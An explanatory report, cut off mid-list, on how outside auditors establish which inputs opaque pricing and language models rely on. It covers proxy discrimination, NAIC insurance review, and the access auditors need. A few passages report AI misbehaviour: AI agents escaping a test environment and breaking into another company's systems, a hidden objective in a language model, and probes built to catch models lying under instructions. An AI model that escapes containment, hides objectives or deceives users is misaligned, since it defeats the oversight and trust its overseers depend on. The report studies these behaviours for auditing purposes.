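# How outside auditors can establish which inputs an opaque model relies on

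## What it means for a model to rely on an input

A model is a procedure that takes in information about a case and returns an output, such as a price, a credit decision or a passage of text. Each piece of that information is an input. Companies use models to set insurance premiums and air fares, screen job applicants and decide who may borrow. Many companies make public statements about the inputs, for example that the model ignores race or how much extra a particular customer would pay. In an outside audit, someone who does not work for the company tries to find out whether such a statement is true.

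Many of these statements concern a protected group, meaning people whom the law protects from discrimination based on a shared characteristic such as race or sex. Others concern manipulative inputs, which a company uses to exploit the person affected. Either sort of input is a prohibited input if a law, a contract or the company's public promise rules it out.

Delta Air Lines made a promise of this kind in 2025. In a July 21 letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025), US senators warned that the airline's plans for AI pricing would probably raise fares to each customer's "pain point". An estimate of that point would be a manipulative input. Delta's chief external affairs officer, Peter Carter, replied on July 31 that the airline neither had nor planned any fare product that targets customers with individualized prices based on personal data, according to Travel Weekly's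 *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy*. He also wrote that ticket pricing "never takes into account personal data".

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) explained why Delta's statement settles little. Companies often define "personal data" narrowly, as names, email addresses and phone numbers, which leaves out browsing behavior, purchase history and perhaps even a frequent flyer number. A model that receives no personal data under any definition could still receive the time, an approximate location, the web browser and the make of the device, all of which may correlate with price sensitivity. Two customers could therefore see different fares even if Delta's statement is true.

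The verb is as slippery as the noun. "Does the model use X?" can mean at least four things:

1. Does X reach the model?
2. Does the output change when X changes and everything else stays the same?
3. Do other inputs stand in for X?
4. Do outcomes differ between groups of people who differ in X?

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) made similar distinctions when surveying how researchers define the term. He asked separately whether a model uses the sensitive attribute, whether another input can predict that attribute, whether the model uses that other input, and whether the decisions are associated with the attribute, which he called "bottom line impact". A company can answer one of these questions honestly without answering the others.

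### One insurer, four answers

A hypothetical car insurer uses a pricing model with two inputs, driving record and area. The model multiplies a base price of $1,000 by a number for each input, called a relativity, which depends on the driver's category. For driving record, the relativity is 0.9 for the 80% of drivers without an accident and 1.4 for the rest. For area, it is 0.8 for the half of drivers who live in area A and 1.2 for the half who live in area B. A protected group makes up 20% of the drivers in area A and 80% of those in area B. Driving record is independent of both area and group, so members of the group have accidents as often as other drivers.

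| Area and record | Premium | Share of members | Share of non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no accident | $720 | 16% | 64% |
| A, accident | $1,120 | 4% | 16% |
| B, no accident | $1,080 | 64% | 16% |
| B, accident | $1,680 | 16% | 4% |

This model does not receive group membership as an input. The application form has no field for it, and an auditor with the complete list of inputs could quickly confirm this.

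Changing a driver's group doesn't change the premium either. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives the usual formal version of this test, in which a decision is biased if the model would decide differently for someone identical in everything except the protected input. In symbols, bias means that *m*(*x*, *p*) ≠ *m*(*x*, *p*′), where *m* is the model, *x* is all the other inputs, and *p* and *p*′ are two values of the protected one. An accident-free driver in area B pays $1,080 whether or not she belongs to the group. But the insurer passes almost by default, because its model has no *p* to change. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that, in general, tests of explicit use require the protected attribute to be an input. A model can also receive an input that has no effect, as it would if the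 insurer collected group membership and gave everyone a relativity of 1.0 for it.

Area, unlike driving record, helps predict membership. Someone who guesses "member" for every driver in area B and "non-member" for every driver in area A will be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Area also affects the model's output, since moving from A to B raises any driver's premium by half. Area is therefore a proxy in the broad sense, a permitted input that carries information about a prohibited one.

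It is harder to say whether area stands in for group membership in a more damning sense. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele, which correlates with race. The test is obviously relevant to predicting sickle cell anemia, and he finds it odd to call it a proxy for race in that use. Area could be similar if claims in area B really cost 50% more. If claims cost the same in both areas, claims costs don't justify the relativities. The set-up above omits claims costs, so the price formula alone can't settle the question.

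The outcomes do differ, with members paying $1,120 on average and non-members paying $880. All of the $240 gap comes from area, because both groups average $800 in area A and $1,200 in area B. An auditor who compares members with non-members within each area will correctly report no difference, and one who compares them overall will correctly report a difference of $240.

Behind this lies a distinction between observing an input and intervening on it, which Tschantz treats as basic. To observe that a driver is a member is also to learn that she probably lives in area B, and so to expect a higher premium. To intervene is to switch her membership while her area and record stay where they are, which cuts the link with area and leaves the premium alone. The observed difference is $240 and the effect of the intervention is zero. (If membership itself limited where people could live, a fuller experiment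 would let the address change along with the group, and some of the $240 would come back.)

Conversely, a model can use group membership and still produce equal average outcomes, so equal outcomes are no evidence that a company has kept a promise to ignore the group. Suppose the insurer closed the gap by asking drivers whether they belong to the group, then multiplying members' premiums by 0.893 and everyone else's by 1.136. Both groups would now average $1,000, but the model would be using the prohibited input, and switching any member to non-member would raise that driver's premium by about 27%.

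Suppose area is a perfect proxy for the protected group, with every member living in area B and everyone else in area A. One insurer applies the relativities 0.8 and 1.2 by area, and a competitor applies the same numbers by group. Every real driver would get the same bill from both, but the test of changing the protected input would flag only the competitor. Sonna and Grastien proved that such a pair of models exists whenever an input allows one to infer the protected attribute, even if only in some circumstances. In the German credit data they used as an illustration, no single woman had applied for a loan to buy a car, so an approval based on "single" and "car" could only go to a man. They concluded that the usual definition of bias is inadequate where proxies exist, and that seems right. The definition is still useful when an insurer has promised not to collect or consult the attribute,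 because it distinguishes the competitor, which uses the attribute as an input, from the first insurer, which doesn't.

Even a carefully constructed insurance price can fail common tests of fairness. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) gives the standard warning that the unawareness price, which is actuaries' term for the expected claims cost given only the permitted inputs, can still discriminate indirectly through inputs that correlate with the one left out. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) presents a statistical model in which the permitted inputs capture everything relevant to claims and the protected attribute adds nothing. The resulting price is free of discrimination by construction, yet it fails all three of the most popular criteria for fairness between groups. The invented insurer would be in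 much the same position if area fully explained the difference in claims.

### The same split in real prices

British car insurance offers a close real-world parallel. The Association of British Insurers says its industry never uses ethnicity in pricing, according to LBC's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. In 2021 the charity Citizens Advice commissioned 649 mystery-shopping attempts, in which testers posed as customers to get quotes, using six personas and eight postcodes. Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market* reported that changing the customer's name made no statistically significant difference to the price. Changing the area did make a difference, with quotes at least £280 higher in the tested areas with large Black and South Asian populations than in largely white ones.

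The charity checked whether crime, deprivation, road accidents or population density could explain the difference and said, in a release carried by Wired-Gov, that they could not. In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, examined the question with better data, which covered 6 million policies, over half the market, and included both predicted and actual claims costs. The FCA's *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* reports large differences in premiums before adjusting for risk and much smaller ones after. The FCA concluded that differences in risk between areas "overwhelmingly explained" the gap.

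The two findings conflict less than the headlines suggested. People in those postcodes received higher quotes, and insurers expected higher claims there. The charity had no access to claims costs, and its four risk measures were a poor substitute. The name test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because changing the name has no effect if an insurer's model never receives it, whatever else the model does.

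The choice of test can determine whether an auditor detects a proxy. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) analyzed publicly available quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Among zip codes of similar risk, every insurer charged more in minority areas, by $34 to $158 a year. They then tested for proxies by measuring how much the weight on a permitted input changes when the protected attribute is added to the calculation. The standard formula for this test flagged none of the insurers, while their corrected formula found a statistically significant change at all 34, which was large enough to cross their threshold at 16. They present these results as an illustration because the data describe zip codes, not individual drivers.

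### How US states regulate insurance prices

In the United States, the states are mainly responsible for regulating insurance prices, and most of them prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under the Arizona State Legislature's *20-383. Rate standards*, a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high underwriting profit, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the service. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Standards for rates* (2020), a rate is inadequate if it is clearly too low to cover projected losses and expenses, or if continuing to charge it would tend to create a monopoly.

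Insurers routinely discriminate between good and bad risks, and the law expects them to. Prices are "unfairly discriminatory" in the technical sense when differences between them do not match differences in expected costs. Evidence that they do match is called actuarial justification. Legislatures also ban some inputs, whatever their relation to cost.

Insurers explain and justify their prices in documents called rate filings. Some states must approve a filing before the insurer can charge the new prices. Others let the insurer charge them as soon as it files, or file afterwards, and a few require no filing. The model in a filing is usually a generalized linear model, in which each input has a visible coefficient. The invented insurer's formula has this form, because taking logarithms turns its multiplication into a sum with one term for each input: log(premium) = log(1,000) + log(record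 relativity) + log(area relativity).

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025) publishes a manual for reviewing such models. Under the manual, reviewers should get a list of all the data elements the model uses from each source, determine whether each input relates to expected differences in loss or expense, and check that none reflects a prohibited characteristic. Many state insurance departments have no actuaries, so NAIC staff carry out technical reviews for them on request. In those reviews, staff do not separately analyze whether inputs correlate with unlawful characteristics or whether outcomes differ between groups.

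The traditional review is good at checking what reaches the model and whether cost justifies it. If claims in area B cost 50% more than in area A, the hypothetical insurer could well pass without anyone computing the $240. But Huang and Hooker note that Colorado and New York now require firms to show that their pricing does not discriminate against protected groups. NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), a model law from an association of state legislators, also treats proxy discrimination as unfair discrimination in all kinds of insurance.

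### Who the outside auditors are

Regulators have a great advantage because they can compel answers. On October 28, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into personalized pricing and compensation (FTC, 2026). It ordered nine companies, including Delta, to disclose how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The companies had 45 days to respond, and the agency can go to federal court if they refuse (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). This power does not help much if the orders go to the wrong companies. In an earlier study, the FTC sent orders to consultancies that sold pricing tools, and it now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions."

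Hired firms work under contract for the company itself or for one of its critics. Europe Economics, which did the mystery shopping for Citizens Advice, could not see inside the insurers. A firm that the company hires may see far more, on terms the company negotiates. Researchers mostly work with what is public, as Huang and Hooker did with the Illinois quotes, and so do journalists. BBC Verify did mystery shopping on British car insurance, changing the postcode and keeping the driver's age, job, driving history and car model fixed, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*. Insurers answered that an area's claims history matters, but a journalist cannot get that history from a quote.

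### From a fixed list to open-ended text

All of these auditors have an advantage with an insurer's model because its inputs form a fixed list. A language model instead generates text from whatever the customer types, together with the company's instructions and any documents or earlier messages that the company's software adds.

Georgetown Law's brief on Delta, which is about airline data, describes how a company might count the name "Pope Leo" as personal information but not a description of him by his Vatican address and his position as leader of the Catholics. Anyone who reads the description knows that it refers to him. A language model can often make the same inference, so deleting names from the text does not remove identity from it.

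Suppose the invented insurer replaced its form with a language model that reads applicants' emails and recommends a price. One applicant mentions the street where she parks, which gives the model her area although nobody asked for it. Another mentions a religious holiday or writes in a regional dialect, which may reveal group membership too. The auditor can no longer find out what reaches the model by reading a list of fields, and has to consider what a capable reader could infer from the text.

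Changing one input alone is also harder in an email than in the form. The auditor can switch "A" to "B" in the form without changing anything else, but replacing the holiday mentioned in an email may also alter the tone, the length or the impression of the writer's income, and any of these could change the price. An email also contains more possible stand-ins for the group, since any turn of phrase might carry some information about it.

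Comparing outcomes carries over best to chatbots, provided the output is still a number, but often it is not. A chatbot might quote two customers the same premium but mention a discount to only one of them, so the auditor has to decide what counts as a difference before measuring any.

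## Obtaining the documents and access an audit needs

To check a claim about a model's inputs, an auditor needs documents about the model, access to the model itself, or both. Documents are the place to start, because they show the auditor what to test. The white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* gives US insurance regulators a detailed list of what to request. The NAIC adopted the paper in 2021 and reprints it in its review manual.

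### What insurance reviewers request

The list is about thirty pages long and covers generalized linear models for car and home insurance. Each item has a level from 1 to 4 that indicates when the reviewer should ask for it.

| Level | When a reviewer needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | Every data element that goes into the model, listed by source |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the most basic models | Which states the data came from, and why they are relevant to the state where the insurer is filing |
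| 3 | When the answers so far leave a concern | Finer detail on parts of the model already described |
| 4 | When serious concerns remain | A reconciliation of the insurer's data with outside reports |

The NAIC estimates that insurers should already have more than half of the items on file. About a quarter take a little analysis to produce, and the last quarter take more. This split helps auditors who lack a regulator's powers, because a company will find it harder to justify withholding a document it already has than declining to do new work.

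The list of data elements matters most for checking a claim about inputs, but a list that covers only the main model can leave out a lot. Insurers often feed the output of one model into another. A credit score, for example, is one item on the pricing model's list, though the vendor may have built it from dozens of pieces of information. Reviewers who follow the white paper get the vendor's name, the version of the score, everything that goes into it and the source of the data, and then review the score in the same way as the main model. An auditor who skips this step could confirm that race is not on the list but miss a close proxy for race among the score's inputs.

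The request also has to cover everything that determines the premium. Suppose the invented insurer's model still has two inputs, area and driving record, but the company adjusts each premium afterwards based on how likely the customer is to shop around. An accurate list of the model's inputs would then leave out the manipulative input. The NAIC has reviewers find out how the model's output combines with characteristics outside the model that affect the premium. With that information, an auditor can also recompute what real customers paid.

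The auditor needs the model's coefficients along with their standard errors or significance tests. A coefficient shows how strongly the model responds to an input, and the standard error, which statistical software reports beside it, measures how far that estimate might be off by chance. In the invented insurer's formula, a driver in area B pays 1.5 times as much as one in area A, which is a difference of log(1.5), or about 0.41, in the logarithmic version. With a standard error of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.36 to 1.65, and the data would clearly support a higher price in area B. With a standard error of 0.25, it would run from about 0.92 to 2.45, and the data would be compatible with no difference. The coefficient alone doesn't show this uncertainty, and the NAIC warns that these models in effect treat their data as fully credible, however little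 of it there is.

Insurers consult the model's estimates when they select their relativities (the price ratios between groups), but the two can differ, so the auditor should get both. If the model estimates that claims costs are 30% higher in area B than in area A and the insurer charges 50% more in area B, something other than the model accounts for the rest. It might be caution, or a guess at how much people in area B will tolerate.

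The NAIC also wants validation evidence for the whole rating plan, not just the statistical model. One common form of validation compares predictions with claims not used to build the model, which can reveal that area B's extra cost was a fluke in the original data. But a good validation result is not evidence that a company has kept a promise about inputs, because a model can predict claims very well by using a prohibited input.

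Less transparent models need a different list. A random forest, for example, averages the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Area might appear in hundreds of those questions in combination with other inputs, so the forest has no single coefficient for it. The NAIC has added appendices to the white paper for other model types, and it warns that standard significance tests may not exist for them. As of June 2025, the checklist of documents that a state must collect before asking NAIC staff for help still covered only generalized linear models, with others to follow.

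A random forest has no coefficients, but an auditor can ask for its trees and the settings used to build them, such as the number of trees and their maximum depth. The auditor can then search the trees for a prohibited input. If none of them contains it, the forest does not use it directly. Working out how much the forest relies on an input that does appear takes further calculation.

### How a review runs

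A state regulator first collects the insurer's documents and checks a shared database to see whether someone has already reviewed the same model. If nobody has, the regulator can request a review, and the NAIC's staff reply with a date within two business days. They write a technical report, and the state decides which questions to put to the insurer as formal objections. Staff reserve two further slots to review the insurer's replies, which they aim to do within 30 days. If high- or medium-priority questions are still open after that, the state arranges a call with the insurer. The reports go into the database, where regulators in all participating states can read them.

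States pay nothing for this, but capacity is limited. Staff mostly limit themselves to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors that operate in ten or more states. They accept no more than two new models a month from any one state.

NAIC staff have no regulatory authority. They do not write the objections or recommend whether a state should accept a model or any particular input. Under the white paper, reviewers find out what an insurer did to verify that outside data were "lacking in obvious correlation to protected classes", but nobody at the NAIC then measures the correlation, so a state that wants to know it has to measure it itself. The white paper lists proxies and unequal effects on different groups among the topics outside its scope that a committee might take up in future.

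Other outside auditors can't see most of this, because the reports are confidential and only regulators may read them. Under its agreement with the states, the NAIC must use its best efforts to resist outside demands for confidential material, including subpoenas, unless the state that supplied the material consents. Auditors are more likely to get rate filings. Each state has its own confidentiality rules, and the NAIC cautions insurers that a filing may become public. A researcher or journalist should try several states where the insurer does business, since one may release what another withholds.

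### The 2026 pilot of an AI questionnaire

Rate filings are about prices. Insurers also use AI to choose whom to insure, to handle claims and to answer customers, and much of that never appears in a filing. In 2025 the NAIC drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to help regulators find out about these uses. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. By version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) released at the end of August, the tool had become the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. It has four parts:

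- **Exhibit A** counts the insurer's AI systems and models in each area of the business and describes their uses.
- **Exhibit B** covers governance, including who oversees the systems and how the company checks those it buys from vendors.
- **Exhibit C** collects details of high-risk models, such as the version, the developer, known limitations and the date of the last test.
- **Exhibit D** covers the types of data that go into the models.

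Exhibit D comes closest to a list of inputs. It has 25 rows for types of data, including household composition, voice analysis and social media. For each type, the insurer describes how the model uses it and gives the source. But the categories are coarse. Age, gender and ethnicity or race share a single row, so the regulator has to rely on the insurer's description to tell whether a model uses race or only age. The NAIC suggests that regulators may want to follow up by requesting a data dictionary, which defines every field in a dataset. An auditor testing a claim about inputs should always request one.

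Exhibit A may help more in finding manipulative inputs. The NAIC's examples of AI uses include price optimization, demand modeling and retention modeling. Demand and retention models can estimate how customers will respond to a price and whether they will stay. A company that has such a model but says it ignores willingness to pay should be able to explain what it does with the estimates.

Each insurer sets its own criteria for a high-risk model. This is a serious weakness, because a company could keep a model out of Exhibit C by rating it as moderate risk. Version 5.0 partly addresses this by letting regulators request an inventory of all the models in the areas they are examining, with the company's rating of each model's risk before any safeguards. The exhibits still collect only descriptions and documents, and don't let regulators run the models.

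Companies can describe their governance without having much documentation of it. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to the regulators in August. According to the NAIC's minutes, the most consistent answer he gets to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop, but he mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. He suggested that a company should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Any auditor could usefully make the same request, because a specific case is harder to make up than a policy.

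Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that trade groups heavily criticized the tool at the regulators' fall 2025 meeting. The life insurers' association, ACLI, complained that the accelerated timetable left too little time for careful review, and wanted regulators to develop the tool more thoroughly before piloting it. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) was more favorable and called the exhibits "a structured yet flexible foundation".

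Minutes from the NAIC (2026) record a repeated dispute over whether a questionnaire about AI should cover generalized linear models, which insurers have used in pricing for decades. Version 5.0 includes them but counts them in separate columns. That seems the right decision for anyone interested in inputs. The invented insurer's $240 gap came from a formula with two inputs, and a questionnaire that left out such formulas would have missed it.

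Some pilot states added the exhibits to examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent them out as an ad hoc questionnaire, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. This difference will make the answers hard to compare. The NAIC's August materials describe the changes to the questions but not the insurers' answers. They set out a plan to survey the participating companies until September 30, hold two more rounds of public comment and consider a final version in November.

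### Black-box and white-box access

To check the descriptions, an auditor has to work with the model itself. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its internal activity as it handles a case. Access between these two levels, such as seeing the model's confidence score for each answer, is called grey-box access.

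For a very small model, the difference hardly matters. Someone who knows that the invented insurer uses only area and driving record can learn every price the model can produce by requesting four quotes, which come back as $720, $1,120, $1,080 and $1,680. To learn why area B costs more, the auditor would have to go back to the documents, because neither the quotes nor white-box access would explain it.

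A language model that reads applicants' emails is harder to audit, because nobody can test it on every possible email and there are more parts to ask about. Imsirovic told the NAIC's working group that a modern AI system may include its prompt, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions as well as the model. An auditor should therefore request the company's standing instructions to the model, a description of the records its software can look up, and logs of the complete text that reached the model in a sample of real cases. The logs are the closest equivalent to an insurer's list of inputs. They could show that a customer's purchase history reached the model, but not whether it affected the price.

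Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that outsiders have reverse engineered features of a model and extracted its training data with only black-box access. They also describe how restrictive the terms of access can be. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

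Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. Some treat black-box access as the necessary minimum, while others argue that it is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team with only black-box access did not. This suggests that greater access helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, which may explain much of the team's success.

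### What more access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to separate the value of access from the value of data and computing power, which an auditor can also run short of. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that receives whatever an auditor could see and returns a verdict. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They trained probes for each combination of access, data and computing power on each of three audit tasks.

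| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to this query or to a different one? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
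| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The aim was to find out when one resource can replace another. Let *P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) be the best performance an auditor can achieve with access *a*, *n* queries and computing power *c*. A level curve joins all the combinations that give the same *P*. If a curve includes one combination with much access and few queries and another with little access and many queries, the auditor can trade access for queries without losing performance. This trade is impossible where no number of queries makes up for the missing access.

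#### Estimating a fairness gap

The classifiers in this task made yes-or-no predictions from five inputs, one of which was group membership. Goyal and colleagues trained them on synthetic data, pushing some toward large gaps between the groups and others toward small ones. Access to the model's internals reduced the average error in the estimated gap only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

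This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs already contain the answer, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. Suppose that a model approves about half of each group, and an auditor without a trained probe simply counts approvals. With 100 queries split evenly between the groups, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.10. Getting that down to 0.01 takes about 10,000 queries. (In practice, access and data are harder to separate than they were in the simulation, since an auditor who has the weights can run as many queries as the budget allows.)

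This is the closest of the three tasks to an audit of prices, but the gap, like the hypothetical insurer's $240, describes outcomes and doesn't show which inputs the model used.

#### Catching swapped answers

Black-box testing depends on the company returning the model's real answers. In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's output for a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute so that it reversed the prediction but was otherwise hard to tell from the real one. An insurer could similarly deceive an auditor by returning a different applicant's quote whenever the true quote would look bad.

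Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the score then rose by 0.08 when the probe was given the number behind the answer, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer, by almost nothing with the middle layer, and by 0.05 with the first. They think the first layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost.

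With those gains, the average is roughly 0.7, which is far from reliable, though it includes probes with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Larger probes rarely worked better than smaller ones, except for the very smallest.

#### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, whose weights are all public. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

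Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts made up for much of the lack of hidden layers, but not all of it. Without hidden layers, going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 raised the AUROC by about 0.17, to 0.90. With one hidden layer, the probe reached 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

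The results behind these averages differ between models. Probes that used only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised the score by 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could fully make up for the lack of access to the hidden layers. A regulator who wrote a general rule on minimum access after testing one model could easily get it wrong for another.

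The probes also did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probe had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On one of these other kinds, in which the model changes its usual answer because the user has harmful intent, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often lowered scores on new kinds of lie, and for some kinds so did more access, plausibly because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. Someone who built a similar probe to detect hidden use of race would face the same difficulty, because they would have to train it on models known to use race, and the company's model might use race differently.

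#### Bargaining for access

All of these audits were simulations in which Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers. For the first two tasks, they could train each probe on more than a thousand models with known answers, which a real auditor would not have. Those models were tiny, with three hidden layers each. The language models were far larger, but the lies came from a benchmark, not a company's product. The results could understate what an auditor can do, because another method might do better with the same resources, or overstate it, because the charts show the best of 64 runs at each setting. No task involved establishing whether a model relies on a particular input. The numbers are therefore too specific to these experiments to write into a contract, but the differences between the tasks have straightforward explanations and seem likely to hold more widely.

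An auditor may have to bargain over access. Suppose an insurer refuses to share the weights of its email-reading model and offers 10,000 free queries instead. If the auditor wants to measure the difference in average premiums between two groups, they should probably accept, because that many queries would be almost as useful as white-box access. If the auditor suspects that the company will doctor the answers, more queries through the same channel would help very little. The auditor should then insist on seeing some of the model's internal activity or on a way to run the model without going through the company.

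## Requiring a justification for each input

To judge whether prices are legitimate, US insurance regulators need more than a complete list of inputs. They require actuarial justification, meaning the insurer must show that differences in price match differences in expected cost. The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) recommends how states should review prices that depart from the cost estimate.

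### From expected cost to the price charged

An actuary first estimates what a customer will cost the insurer. The estimate covers claims, the expense of handling them and of selling and running the policy, and a reasonable profit, with an allowance for investment income. The price this estimate supports is called the indicated premium. Managers then choose the price to charge, called the selected premium. A reviewer compares the two and asks the insurer to explain any gap.

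Take the earlier case in which claims cost 30% more in area B but the invented insurer charges 50% more. Area relativities of 0.87 and 1.13 would fit the data, while the insurer uses 0.8 and 1.2. For drivers without an accident, the comparison looks like this:

| Area | Indicated premium | Selected premium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $783 | $720 | −$63 |
| B | $1,017 | $1,080 | +$63 |

Half the drivers live in each area, so the gaps cancel out and the insurer's revenue is the same as it would be at the indicated prices. A regulator who looked only at total profit would miss the problem.

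An insurer can have good reasons for a gap, such as a cost estimate based on too few claims to be precise. For example, charging 50% more in area B would be compatible with the data if the area coefficient had a standard error of 0.10, but not if the standard error were 0.05. In the second case, the insurer would need another explanation.

Insurers also use caps, which spread a large price change over several renewals. A capped customer usually reaches the full new price within three renewals, according to the NAIC. The NAIC recommends that regulators accept a selected rate between the current rate and the indicated one, provided the insurer's reasons reflect expected costs. An insurer that goes outside that range has to disclose this and show that the rate is consistent with actuarial principles.

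The paper also suggests that states could require insurers to give the current, indicated and selected figures in a filing, explain every deviation for each rating characteristic, and disclose any model of customer demand they used to select rates. Insurers would also report how many customers face a price change of each size.

All of this depends on the insurer calculating the indicated premium honestly. The NAIC conceded that regulators lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' models and calculations independently. An insurer could therefore hide a markup by inflating its cost estimate, so an auditor who can get the claims data should recalculate at least some of the indicated premiums.

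### Correlation or explanation

Regulators and insurers disagree about whether correlation with losses is enough to justify an input, or whether the insurer should also be able to explain the correlation.

In a draft of their white paper on predictive models, regulators asked modelers "to go beyond correlation and document their basic, causal understanding" of how each input relates to risk. They were concerned that data mining can turn up meaningless correlations. This concern is justified up to a point, since an insurer that tries 400 useless inputs and keeps those that pass a significance test at the 5% level will keep about 20 by chance.

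The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) objected in March 2020 that this was not the law. It cited court decisions that judge an input by its predictive accuracy and reject any need for a causal connection to losses. It also cited actuarial authorities who consider the line between causal and non-causal inputs ambiguous, and who prefer correlated inputs because they make premiums more accurate. NAMIC argued that if society wants to ban a predictive input, the legislature should do it. The think tank R Street (2019) pointed out that the draft acknowledged going beyond the actuaries' own professional standard. R Street also said that credit-based insurance scores, whose connection with driving is far from obvious, had greatly improved insurers' ability to price risk.

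NAMIC also called the regulators' description of data mining a caricature, and ordinary validation does deal with much of the problem of accidental correlations. If the insurer tests its 20 accidental finds on new data, only about one will pass again. But an input that predicts claims only because it is a proxy for a protected group will keep passing, and asking for an explanation gives the insurer a chance to rule that out. An explanation alone is weak evidence, because a clever modeler can invent a plausible one for almost any correlation.

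The dispute is about which inputs an insurer may use. Resolving it wouldn't determine how much each input may change the price, so an insurer can still set prices that don't reflect cost even if every input passes both tests.

### Charging by willingness to pay

Price optimization is one way to break that link. The NAIC uses the term for setting prices with models that maximize or minimize a business measure, such as profit or the share of customers who renew. Many of these models use the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in price.

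Suppose an insurer has two groups of 100 customers. Every customer pays $1,000 and costs $800 to insure, so each group earns the insurer $20,000 in profit. If the insurer raised the price to $1,100, two customers would leave the first group, and profit from that group would rise to 98 × $300 = $29,400. In the second group, 40 would leave, and profit would fall to 60 × $300 = $18,000. An insurer that cares only about profit will raise the price for the first group alone, although both groups cost the same to insure.

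Insurers adjusted prices to account for competition long before they had software for it, but they usually relied on judgment and applied the change to a broad group, such as everyone in a territory. Newer tools allow much finer adjustments. Some change the relativities already in the rating plan, a method vendors call ratebook optimization. Others add a new factor based on predicted demand, or set a separate price for each customer.

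Earnix, which sells price optimization software, surveyed insurers in 2013, and 45% of the large ones said they used some form of price optimization. State regulators told the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) that they had received few filings that identified it.

Maryland became the first state to act explicitly against the practice, in a bulletin of October 2014. California followed in February 2015 with a very broad definition that covered "any method of taking into account" an individual's or a class's willingness to pay more than others. The NAIC declined to recommend a definition. It instead named four practices that it considered inconsistent with the ban on unfair discrimination:

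- using price elasticity of demand
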